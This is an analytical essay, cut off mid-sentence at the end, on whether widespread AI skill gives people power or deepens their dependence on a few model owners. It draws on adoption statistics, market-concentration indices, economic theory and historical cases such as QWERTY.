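# Does widespread AI skill protect a population from dependence on a few model owners?

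## Who uses AI, who owns the models, and what dependence means

An artificial intelligence (AI) model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer produces through long and costly training. Most people who use such a model don't have a copy of the file. They send requests over the internet to a company that keeps it on servers it controls, and the company decides what the service costs, what it may do and when it ends. A model owner is whoever has that control over the weights, usually a company and sometimes a state. Use of these services has spread through whole populations since 2022, and writers on technology disagree about how this affects the distribution of power. A population that is skilled with AI may come to share in the power AI gives, or it may come to rely on the owners for more and more of what it does.

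Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 70.1% of people aged 15 to 64 in the United Arab Emirates used a generative AI product (one that produces text, code or images on request) in the first quarter of 2026, the highest share of any economy. The United States, where several developers of frontier models (the most capable in existence) have their headquarters, ranked 21st at 31.3%. No frontier model has an Emirati owner. The country does train models, the best known being Abu Dhabi's Falcon series, but its lead in adoption doesn't come from them. Middle East AI News' *UAE leads world in AI adoption rates*, which covered an earlier Microsoft report that put the Emirati figure at 59.4%, also concluded that adoption can be rapid without frontier-level development at home. Adoption figures alone don't show whether experience with AI would help people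 in the Emirates cope if foreign suppliers stopped serving them, or whether they would simply have more to lose than anyone else.

### Three kinds of skill

Being "good with AI" can mean having any of three largely unrelated abilities. Use skill is the ability to get good results from a system someone else supplies. Judging skill is the ability to tell when the system's output is wrong, biased or serving someone else's interest. Building skill is the ability to adapt, run or train models without the owner's help.

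Programmers can be skilled at using AI without being skilled at judging its output. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues note a concern in *Democratising AI* that people who rely on coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot are overconfident and write less secure code. Such programmers produce working software faster than before, but they can't spot the security flaws in it.

"Vibe coding" is an example of use skill without building skill. It means describing a program in ordinary language and then refining what the model produces. Microsoft reports that people who are not developers now do this too, and that the number of new code projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site it owns, rose from 14.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 21.3 million a year later. A shopkeeper can make a valuable booking system this way. If the model's supplier closes the account, the shopkeeper keeps the system but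 loses the only means of changing it.

AI companies say they are "democratising" AI. *Democratising AI*, a paper by Seger and colleagues written mostly at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, distinguishes four meanings of the word, which helps separate what AI skills might be good for. Democratising use means making AI easier for many people to use. Democratising development means helping more people contribute to designing and building systems. Democratising profits means spreading the money that goes to whoever builds and controls them. Democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be used, developed and shared.

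These goals can conflict. A public with real influence might vote to restrict access to a dangerous system, which would make governance more democratic but use and development less so. Seger and colleagues therefore give governance the main role and treat wider use, development and profits as matters of access with no inherent value. Skill in using AI belongs with wider use, and skill in building it with wider development. Neither skill is itself a share of the profits or a vote on the rules, so anyone who claims that a skilled population is a powerful one needs to explain how people would use their skill to gain either.

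### Dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson supplied the definition of dependence that fits this question best, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). One party's dependence on another rises with how much it values what the other supplies, and falls with how easily it could get the same thing elsewhere. Power is the same relation seen from the other end. The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

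$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

Emerson's definition has no units, but a version in money is easy to write down. Let $V$ be what a user gains in a year from the present supplier, $O$ what the best alternative would bring (the outside option), and $S$ the switching cost, which covers time, money and lost skill. If the supplier withdraws, the user loses

$$D = V - (O - S).$$

Suppose a translator earns an extra $10,000 a year with one company's model. A rival's model would bring her $9,000, and moving to it would cost $500, so her dependence, meaning what she would lose by switching, is $1,500. After a year of practice, the first model is worth $20,000 to her. If her skill works only with that product, the rival is still worth $9,000 and her dependence rises to $11,500. If her skill transfers well enough that the rival is now worth $18,000, her dependence is only $2,500. In both cases she is better off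 but more dependent than when she started, and the increase in dependence is much smaller when her skill transfers.

Building skill reduces dependence by raising what a person could earn without the owner's model. If the translator learns to run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, on her own computer and can earn $19,000 with it, her dependence falls back to $1,500 while her income stays the same. Without judging skill, she can't tell whether the $20,000 is real or whether a client is about to find errors in her work. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a count of skilled people can't show how dependent a population is without also knowing whether their skill makes them better at using the owner's model or at working without it.

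Organisations face the same calculation with larger switching costs. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes customers who have adapted their data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one supplier's products and would pay heavily to move. The inclusion of staff skills is striking because governments usually propose training as the remedy. Marciniak sees the greatest risk where a service matters for taking part in economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, the provider decides opaquely, and nobody can obtain an effective review. The first two conditions are close to Emerson's definition, and Marciniak adds the two about procedure.

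Model owners also depend on their users for revenue. One subscriber among hundreds of millions has almost no leverage, but users who act together may have a good deal. Emerson listed forming a coalition among the ways a weaker party can reduce its dependence.

### How many people use AI, and how anyone knows

Microsoft estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% in the second half of 2025. The share was 27.5% in the richer countries of the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, and the gap is growing. The company has since published second-quarter figures. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026), in a report on them, gives 18.8% for the world and 73.3% for the Emirates. For the United States, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 33.0%. (The Chinese report has the Emirates still at 70.1%, which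 is the first-quarter number and probably a slip.)

These are estimates from a model, not survey results. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which covers 147 economies. It starts with telemetry, the anonymised usage data that Microsoft's software sends to the company, and scales it up to account for differences in device access and mobile use. *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) republishes the series and explains important limits. Microsoft directly observes use mainly on Windows desktops and tablets. Some countries without enough data get a regional average, and coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Anyone who visited one of 19 listed tools during the period counts as a user, whether they visited once or every day.

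The 70.1% means that most Emirati adults opened one of these tools at least once in three months, not that they use AI daily. It also doesn't measure skill, since someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe once counts the same as an engineer who uses AI all day. Microsoft's report lists digital skills separately, at about 70% in the Global North and 48% in the Global South, and even those figures cover only basic information and data literacy.

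The 19 tools Microsoft counts include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Mistral and its own Copilot, and none of them is Emirati. A person who runs a downloaded model at home and uses none of these services would not be counted. Microsoft's figure is therefore quite close to the number of people who get AI from a model owner's service, and a high figure is evidence of exposure at least as much as of skill.

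### Whether the owners are few

All this would matter less if there were hundreds of interchangeable suppliers. Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in percent. Four firms with 25% each give an index of 2,500 (4 × 625), one firm with 70% and three with 10% each give 5,200 (4,900 + 300), and a monopolist gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is 4, about 1.9 and 1 in these examples. American competition authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, a threshold equivalent to about five and a half equal-sized firms.

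Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the whole chain of supply on this scale, from the models down to the metals in the chips.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19%, one provider | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63%, three firms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74%, three firms | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, one firm | 4,174 | 2.4 |
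| Advanced packaging (joining processor and memory) | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography (printing the finest circuits) | 100%, ASML | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Cobalt refining | 79%, China | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90%, China | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | 93%, China | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99%, China | 9,804 | 1.0 |

For some steps, Akimitsu gives only the leading share. One firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models, and Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced logic chips. Akimitsu gives no index for electricity because the obstacle there is a wait of about five years to connect a new generator to the American grid.

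The figure for models probably understates concentration among the general public, who are the people at issue. It is equivalent to nearly nine equal providers, which is a competitive market by the American standard. On that figure, the premise that a few companies own the models looks wrong, or at least applied to the wrong part of the industry. But the figure rests on one day's data, 20 July 2026, from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to any of a large number of models. Its customers have already arranged to switch easily. The data don't cover someone who talks to ChatGPT on a phone, or an office worker whose employer has a contract with a single supplier. Akimitsu says that the snapshot is not a census.

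Counting developers gives an even lower figure. Using data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, Akimitsu reports an index of about 490 for the organisations that produced frontier models in 2025, the same as for about twenty developers with equal shares. But this index is based on the number of releases, so a model that hardly anyone adopts counts as much as one with a hundred million users.

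The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra were more pessimistic in 2025. In Akimitsu's summary, they show that economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent push the market for foundation models (large, general-purpose models) towards concentration. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which Marciniak cites, supports their view by documenting the rising cost of leading models. A low score on one platform in one month doesn't refute their claim about where the market is heading, but it is evidence against the claim that the market is already concentrated.

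Concentration is much higher when the same models are grouped by country. Akimitsu finds that the index for frontier models, grouped by their developers' nationality, rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure is provisional and rests on only 23 models. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones 68, and squaring those two shares alone gives about 4,000. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity in July 2026 and American developers 33%, which gives about 5,400 by the same method. All of these figures are far above the 1,800 line, and the two 2026 figures are close to the 5,000 that two countries with equal shares would produce.

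For someone in the Emirates, the number of countries that supply AI models may matter more than the number of firms. Switching from one American supplier to another helps with a price rise, but not with an order from Washington that binds both suppliers.

The layers beneath the models, such as cloud computing, chips and lithography machines, affect users less directly, but they limit how many alternatives can exist. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the industry as a network in which whoever controls a scarce input can set terms for everyone downstream. Marciniak points out that several nominally separate models may run on the same cloud or the same make of chip. A customer who switches between two such models still depends on the same cloud or chip supplier.

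The main danger at the bottom of the supply chain is losing an input altogether, rather than a rise in its price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by only θ%, and for gallium in a chip θ is close to zero. China has shown that access to an input can be cut off. It put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024.

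Hardware also limits what people can do with the skill to build models. Marciniak observes that research groups without industrial-scale computing can study smaller models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. These groups know how to do the work, but in terms of the translator's sum, their skill raises their outside option only as far as their access to chips allows.

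## The case that widespread skill distributes power

People who expect AI to spread power usually start from what it does for one person. Someone who can't write code can now make a working program, and a reporter without research staff can search a huge volume of government records. If most of a population can get such help, those who used to need staff or training for it lose ground to those who didn't have them. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

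1. AI multiplies what one person can do.
2. Nearly everyone can get the multiplier and learn to use it.
3. Many capable people can compete with, scrutinise and resist a powerful few.
4. So widespread skill with AI spreads power through a population.

The conclusion is about relative power, and the first two premises don't establish it by themselves. Suppose a citizen can do 1 unit of work a day and a ministry can do 1,000. If AI makes both ten times as productive, they do 10 and 10,000, and the ministry is still a thousand times stronger. The argument works only if AI helps the weaker side more or if there are thresholds beyond which the stronger side's extra capacity stops mattering. The first is plausible, since the ministry already had lawyers and programmers and the citizen had none. An example of the second is that once a citizen can understand the budget, the ministry can't keep it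 obscure by having a bigger staff. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union has such thresholds in mind in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025), where he compares language models with the printing press, which broke the medieval Church's near-monopoly on reading, interpreting and publishing texts.

### Three versions of the argument

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made this argument part of its official purpose. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), writes that power over superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will either belong to a few companies or be decentralised among people. He prefers the second, and the company's goal is to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) go further and promise everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general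 intelligence, which can do most of what a human mind can). They also say wide distribution is safer, because concentrated power makes societies fragile. They compare it to electricity reaching rural American homes in the 1920s, where the lasting change came from what people chose to do with it. The comparison is a good one, but it also illustrates dependence, since a farm with a new power line gained a great deal and still got its current from a single utility, whose prices state governments had to regulate.

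Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine want people to own AI capability. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, they fear that states and companies will stop investing in people once AI does their work, and they propose to avert catastrophes, diffuse AI to individuals, and democratise institutions. Diffusion has two stages. For as long as possible, developers should build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, so that many people keep earning money and gathering their own know-how and data. Later, when few people can compete with AI at work, those who used the first stage well will own and direct AI systems themselves.

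Most of the measures Drago and Laine list would let people do without the model owner. They want easy fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on one's own data), so that a small firm can build its local knowledge into a model. They also want open-weight models, training runs spread over many computers, and eventually a powerful graphics processor in every home. They cite personal computers as a precedent, arguing that without them, computing would have remained a tool that large companies and bureaucracies used to consolidate power.

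They acknowledge several obstacles. A data centre runs a model cheaply because it pools requests from many users, which a machine at home can't do. Prices could also favour companies over individuals. If a system that does a skilled job costs $20,000 a year, a company can replace an employee with it, but few individuals can afford one to work for them. They also expect AI to raise the rewards to talent, so that more people reach the frontier of their field while the best pull further ahead of everyone else. In that case, the first premise could hold for everyone and inequality would still grow.

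A third version requires much less of the public. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, worries that a small group could use AI to take over a government or an economy. Its *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends that several stakeholders hold powerful capabilities, so that each can check the others. It draws on *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which identifies exclusive access as one of the dangers: a few officials in a company or government might be the only people with superhuman help in strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking. The paper recommends that AI developers share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

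Mass skill isn't necessary for any of that. A legislature's auditors and two or three rival firms might be enough, provided their systems are as strong as the ones they are checking. The second premise looks weakest here, because if a developer's staff can use a model that outsiders can't, the multiplier doesn't reach everyone in the contests where it would matter most, however many people are good with the public models. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the danger of exclusive access in connection with Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities on its own.

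### Orwell's rule about weapons

The idea that a technology's cost decides whom it favours is older than computing. In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), George Orwell thought the urgent question about the new weapon was how hard it was to make. He argued, while expecting exceptions, that ages tend towards despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He therefore considered tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades democratic ones. He credited the musket, which was effective and simple enough for almost any country to produce, with making the American and French revolutions possible. He believed every advance since the rifle had favoured the state over the individual. He counted five states able to fight a major war in 1939 and three in 1945, and thought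 there might eventually be only two.

How Orwell's rule applies to AI depends on what counts as the weapon. Training a frontier model is like building a battleship, while a small model on a laptop is more like a rifle. A ChatGPT account fits neither class, because it is cheap to use but the model behind it is very expensive to make, and the user never possesses that model. A farmer who bought a musket still had it when the gunsmith stopped selling to him. Orwell's rule therefore gives little reason to expect protection for a population whose skill is all in using hosted models, and more reason to expect it for one that can run its own.

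Orwell also wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" only "so long as there is no answer to it", a condition that people who cite him tend to leave out. Citizens with small models may be able to trace corrupt payments through public records, but that won't help them much if officials with larger models can hide the payments better.

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it seemed to Stanley like a tank, a technology that concentrates power. By August 2025 Stanley was much less sure, because more developers could build models and people could do useful work with compressed ones on their own machines. Stanley suggests watching whether training remains big science, whether people can run the models they want locally, and how healthy open-source research is. Stanley doesn't think cost alone determines who benefits from a technology. Photocopiers helped Soviet dissidents spread forbidden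 texts, but some copiers print hidden marks that link a page to the machine it came from. Broadcast television suits a despot, but democracies kept it in check with rules on independence and competition.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers the best historical evidence that breadth of skill matters. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country rises by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. The usual theory is that it rises by dominating the newest industries. General-purpose technologies have uses in most industries, but ordinary firms have to adapt them to their own work, which takes many competent engineers and not just a few brilliant ones. Countries therefore gain from what Ding calls skill infrastructure,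 the education and training systems that widen the base of engineers.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, covers his historical cases. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution with the help of mechanics' institutes, which held lectures at night. Germany had the star chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools across its industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s and was widely expected to catch up with the United States, but computers then spread further and faster through the American economy. Ding also statistically compares software engineering skills across a larger group of countries.

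For AI, the theory predicts that the country with the most people able to adapt the technology will gain the most, whoever trains the best model. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China. In his newsletter ChinAI, he noted in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026) that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He expects the gains to take a decade or more, and calls the contest a marathon in *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND. He concedes that AI which improves itself could spread faster than earlier technologies. Against that, he cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output. This experiment is thin evidence about a whole economy, especially when the technology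 changes so quickly.

Ding's theory gives limited support to the argument about power, for two reasons. First, it concerns engineering skill, which is close to the skill of building AI systems. A country could lead Microsoft's adoption figures, as the Emirates do, without having much of that skill. Second, the theory explains power between nations. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution while most of its adults had no vote, so a nation's lead doesn't necessarily give its people power. Whether schooling itself constrained rulers is a separate historical question. In a review, Daniel Drezner calls the book "devoid of politics" and points out that a burst of productivity creates losers as well as winners. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether dependence on foreign platforms could hold a country back, which is the problem the Emirates face, but Ding's reply doesn't address the question.

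Ding's answer to the point about politics counts against the third premise. He observes that policies that spread a technology benefit many people a little, while policies for a favoured industry benefit a compact group. Compact groups usually lobby better. Millions of capable AI users are a dispersed group, and their skill with AI doesn't organise them.

### Access through one provider

*Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, argues that Altman's choice between a few companies and the people omits the alternative of competing providers. Altman writes instead about access for end users, and on that reasoning OpenAI can remain a central provider while describing itself as a force for decentralisation. The objection is sound, because both of Altman's futures could arrive together. If everyone on Earth had a personal AGI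 from the same company, each person could do far more than before, and that company would be the most powerful organisation in history.

In OpenAI's defence, its principles cover more than access. The first also says that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and not by AI labs alone. This is the right kind of answer because it concerns who governs the supplier, but Altman names no body that would make the decisions and no decision that OpenAI would give up. The Decoder finds it unclear how the pledge could work while AI labs put millions into lobbying through Super PACs, American political funds with no spending limit. Altman also says that OpenAI may at times have to trade some empowerment for more resilience, and he promises to be open about changes to its principles, but users would still have no part in such a decision.

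In their June statement, Altman and Pachocki reject a future in which a few institutions control most of the capability, and they say they want many companies and countries to be able to build AI. They mention open ecosystems and public oversight, and propose an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown. They don't explain how anyone would hold OpenAI to these aims.

OpenAI has competitors, whether or not its principles account for them. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the favourite model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. Someone who accepts the four-step argument can therefore drop OpenAI's version of it and rely on competition between suppliers, although Cursor's users, like OpenRouter's, switch models more easily than most people.

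The appeal to democracy also weakens the argument for widespread skill, because legal protection doesn't depend on how skilled people are. A law that bound OpenAI would protect people who have never used a chatbot as well as it protected experts. Skill would matter if it made voters and regulators better at overseeing AI companies, but that requires skill in judging AI, which people don't get simply by subscribing to a chatbot.

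### Spreading the means of harm

Anything that helps citizens check a government may also help terrorists. 80,000 Hours attaches this warning to its own recommendation and says that the competing risks need careful weighing. Orwell saw the same problem with the atomic bomb. He wrote that if it had been as cheap as a bicycle, it might have ended the centralised police state or "plunged us back into barbarism". If AI makes it easier to engineer a pandemic, giving everyone the strongest AI would also give it to the few people who would try to cause one.

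Drago and Laine answer that society should strengthen its defences first, which is why "avert" comes before "diffuse" in *The Intelligence Curse*. They want companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders, cities to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, and programmers to use AI to rewrite old, insecure software. No single measure would stop every attack, but an attacker would have to get past all of them. Governments would fund the work through programmes like Operation Warp Speed, the American effort that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production.

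They prefer this to locking the technology up for a political reason. They fear centralisation, and an AI catastrophe would probably lead to it, because governments take new powers in a crisis and seldom give them all back. To show where such thinking can lead, they quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of a society in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors around the clock. Anyone who wants AI in many hands therefore has a strong interest in preventing the first disaster.

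Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who regard AI as a powerful but normal technology, reach a similar view by asking what restricting access could achieve. Nuclear controls work, to the extent they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, they write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Effective controls would have to restrict those open models and even paid access to the closed ones. As a precedent for letting dangerous tools spread, they cite programs that find software flaws far faster than any person. These have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited more than attackers, partly because defenders can examine their own systems from the inside.

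If publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months, there are only a few months to harden defenses before frontier capabilities spread, and nobody rebuilds a hospital's computer systems that fast. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk and that restricting access might help for a short while. They explain that so little hardening has happened because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government is bad at, whereas the executive can restrict a few companies with one order. The short lag is a particular problem for Drago and Laine because it makes wide diffusion realistic but leaves little time to prepare for it.

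The narrower sharing that Davidson and colleagues propose avoids much of this. It lets auditors, rival developers and several branches of government use a dangerous system, so that no single group has exclusive access, without releasing the system to the public. But ordinary skilled users gain no power this way, and they have to trust the institutions with access to keep checking one another.

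## The case that widespread skill deepens dependence

Widespread skill with AI may fail to give people power over model owners, and may even strengthen the owners. Skill at using a model is a complement to it, meaning that the skill makes the model more valuable. Someone who is bad with AI has little use for a frontier model, just as someone who can't drive has little use for a car.

Suppose an accounting firm's staff can get good results from an AI model on three kinds of task, each saving the firm $2,000 a year. After a training course they can do so on twelve, so the saving rises from $6,000 to $24,000, and they send the model's owner several times as much work. If the owner withdrew the model and the firm had no substitute, the firm would lose $24,000 a year instead of $6,000. If a million firms trained their staff this way, the owner would have a far bigger market and the economy would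 have far more to lose from one company's decision. How much the owner could extract from these firms depends on bargaining, and above all on whether they have an alternative.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the firm has no substitute for its current model. As in the translator's case, skill that transfers to a rival's model adds much less to dependence on one owner. But the firm's dependence on model owners as a group still rises to $24,000, because the training hasn't improved what the staff could do without any of their models. So the argument holds fairly well for events that hit many suppliers at once, such as an export ban. Showing that skill deepens dependence on one owner would require evidence that the skill works best with that owner's product.

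### Who profits when a skill becomes common

The economist David Teece examines why companies that invent something so often fail to profit from it in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 paper *Profiting from Technological Innovation*. One of his cases is the British firm EMI, which developed the CAT scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was so complicated that hospitals needed training, support and servicing, which EMI couldn't provide well. Technicare and General Electric could, and they were able to copy the scanner's essential features. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced the company into a takeover.

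Teece concludes that the profits from an invention depend on how easily others can imitate it and on who controls the complementary assets, the other things it needs to succeed. Generic assets serve many purposes, like the ordinary factory equipment that makes running shoes. An asset is specialised if either it or the invention depends on the other, and cospecialised if each depends on the other, as with Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops it needed. The owner of a scarce, specialised asset can demand a large share of the profits, but the owner of a generic one can't, because the innovator can find another partner.

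Employers had reason to pay extra for people who could get useful work out of a language model when few could, but once nearly everyone can, the skill becomes a condition of getting the job and adds little to wages. *404 Job Not Found* (2026), a Data & Society policy brief on the American labour market, describes a similar pattern with digital skills, which are increasingly necessary but don't guarantee economic security. It reports that many people who take courses to help them get hired find only short-term, badly paid work.

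The model's owner is in a much better position if the model is hard to copy. Teece writes that an innovator with well-protected technology keeps the advantage when its partners supply something that many others could supply. A mass training programme, often publicly funded, puts a model owner in roughly that position.

His example from the petrochemical industry is closer still to a hosted model. A company that licenses a chemical process from the innovator also needs the right catalyst, and can't learn how to make it by analysing a sample. If the company breaks the licence, the innovator can cut off the supply and perhaps force the plant to close. The engineers' skill at running the plant, however great, doesn't help them make the catalyst.

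The same theory also implies that model owners could lose out. Teece regards strong protection against imitation as the exception, and where imitation is easy he expects profits to go to imitators or to whoever holds the scarce complements. If open-weight models stay close behind the frontier, those complements may be chips, or a sales force that already reaches every large company. Widespread skill would then still enrich some firm, but not necessarily the model's owner. Teece is also explaining how profits are divided between firms, and users who get cheap, excellent service may not mind which firm makes the money.

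### Skill that works with only one product

Some AI skills, such as giving a model enough background and checking its figures, are useful with any supplier. Others lose much of their value when a user changes supplier, which makes switching harder.

Prompts, the instructions people write for a model, tie users to a supplier the least. A user may have spent months adjusting the wording to suit one model, but instructions in plain English mostly carry over to another. Stored history is harder to move. Many assistants keep notes on a user's projects and preferences, and a new supplier's assistant starts without them. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, are probably harder still. Someone has to connect each agent to the company's email and files, set its permissions and learn how it fails, and changing supplier can mean redoing much of that work. The Open Markets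 Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) warns that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies.

Team routines also make it harder to switch models. Colleagues share templates, divide up the checking and teach newcomers their methods, so one person can't easily switch alone. Suppose twenty people each need ten hours to relearn their work, at $50 an hour, and rebuilding the team's agents costs $15,000. Switching then costs $25,000. If a rival provider charged $1,000 a month less, the team would need 25 months to recover that, and few managers would count on AI prices staying the same for that long.

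Those numbers are invented, and good measurements of AI switching costs are hard to find. Switching may also be getting easier, because a capable model can rewrite instructions meant for a competitor and do much of the reconnecting itself. The programmers who changed their favourite model in Cursor nearly every month evidently didn't find it very hard, although Cursor put the rival models side by side for them. A national course supplied by one vendor could make switching harder if it mostly teaches people to use that vendor's menus.

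### The QWERTY keyboard

Typewriters are a much older case of widespread skill keeping a design in use. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) traced the QWERTY keyboard to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his machine to stop its typebars from jamming. Remington began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and competitors soon offered layouts that David considers more sensible. One had a main row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. But between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these other machines began offering QWERTY as well.

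David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and developed on Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices wanted machines that the available typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, so each choice of QWERTY made the next one more likely. He compares this to drawing balls at random from an urn that starts with one red ball and one white, where each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. In this simple version, the share of red settles at an unpredictable level. If the leading colour's advantage grows strongly enough, nearly all the balls end up one colour, and nobody can tell at the start which it will be.

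Costs also pushed manufacturers towards QWERTY. Changing a machine's keys was getting cheaper while retraining typists was getting more expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

David also believed that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence for this. David had cited wartime US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's layout recovered the cost of retraining within ten days. The Library of Congress (2023) mentions the Navy's reported gain of about 74% without questioning it. Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found a copy of the study, as they recount in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). It compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, but compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. By their calculation,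 averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who held the patent on his layout, had reportedly run the experiment himself.

A more careful government test in 1956 went against him. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed on the Dvorak keyboard. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who were given further training on QWERTY.

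This badly weakens David's claim about the wrong keyboard, but it supports the idea that skill creates switching costs. Needing more than a hundred hours of practice to get back to where one started is a large switching cost, and the figure comes from David's critics. It is less clear that QWERTY trapped anyone, because typists may have had nothing better to switch to. In a small 1973 study, which Liebowitz and Margolis also cite, six typists were 2.6% faster after 104 hours of training on Dvorak. At that rate, someone who types two hours a day would save about three minutes a day and need roughly eight working years to recover the training time.

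For AI, it matters more that no company controlled the QWERTY layout. Galbraith and Kay (2025) point out in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that its inventors never patented it and that it soon entered the public domain, whereas Dvorak patented his. Any manufacturer could sell a QWERTY machine, and a typist could take her skill to any office that had one. Millions of people came to rely on the layout without depending on Remington, which couldn't withdraw it or charge them for knowing it. Skill in writing clear instructions in English is portable in the same way. Skill with one supplier's private memory system and agent tools is more like typing skill would have been if Remington had owned QWERTY and could switch off the keyboards.

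### Consumers and agents

In *AI Literacy* (2026), Brady Lund and Zoë Abbie Teel of the University of North Texas argue that the usual way of teaching AI would leave people in a subordinate position even if it worked. They draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that systems of knowledge help determine what people can say and with what authority. They also draw on Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who criticised "banking" education, in which teachers deposit facts in passive students who then learn to adapt to the world instead of changing it.

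Lund and Teel divide the people who use AI into consumers and agents. A consumer takes an AI system's output, judges its quality by established criteria and acts on it, but has no part in shaping how the system produces knowledge. An agent understands that the output reflects choices about data and design, questions those choices, uses AI to produce and contest knowledge, and takes some part in governing it. People with any level of technical ability can fall into either group. A beginner who asks why the system framed a question in a certain way is acting as an agent, while an expert who uses AI purely to get more done is still a consumer.

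They apply this distinction to four AI literacy frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. They acknowledge real differences. UNESCO calls students "co-creators", the Commission and the OECD want learners to be ethical stewards of AI, and Penn State covers equity, labour and democracy. But they read all four as concentrating on how to operate AI, evaluate its output and use it responsibly, without covering in depth the politics of training data or how people could take part in governing AI.

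Lund and Teel say this omission reflects the interests of the institutions that write AI curricula, which are typically the ones that build AI. Their examples don't support that, since the four frameworks come from a government department, a university and international bodies. A simpler explanation is that employers and students ask for practical skills.

They would organise teaching around three connected abilities:

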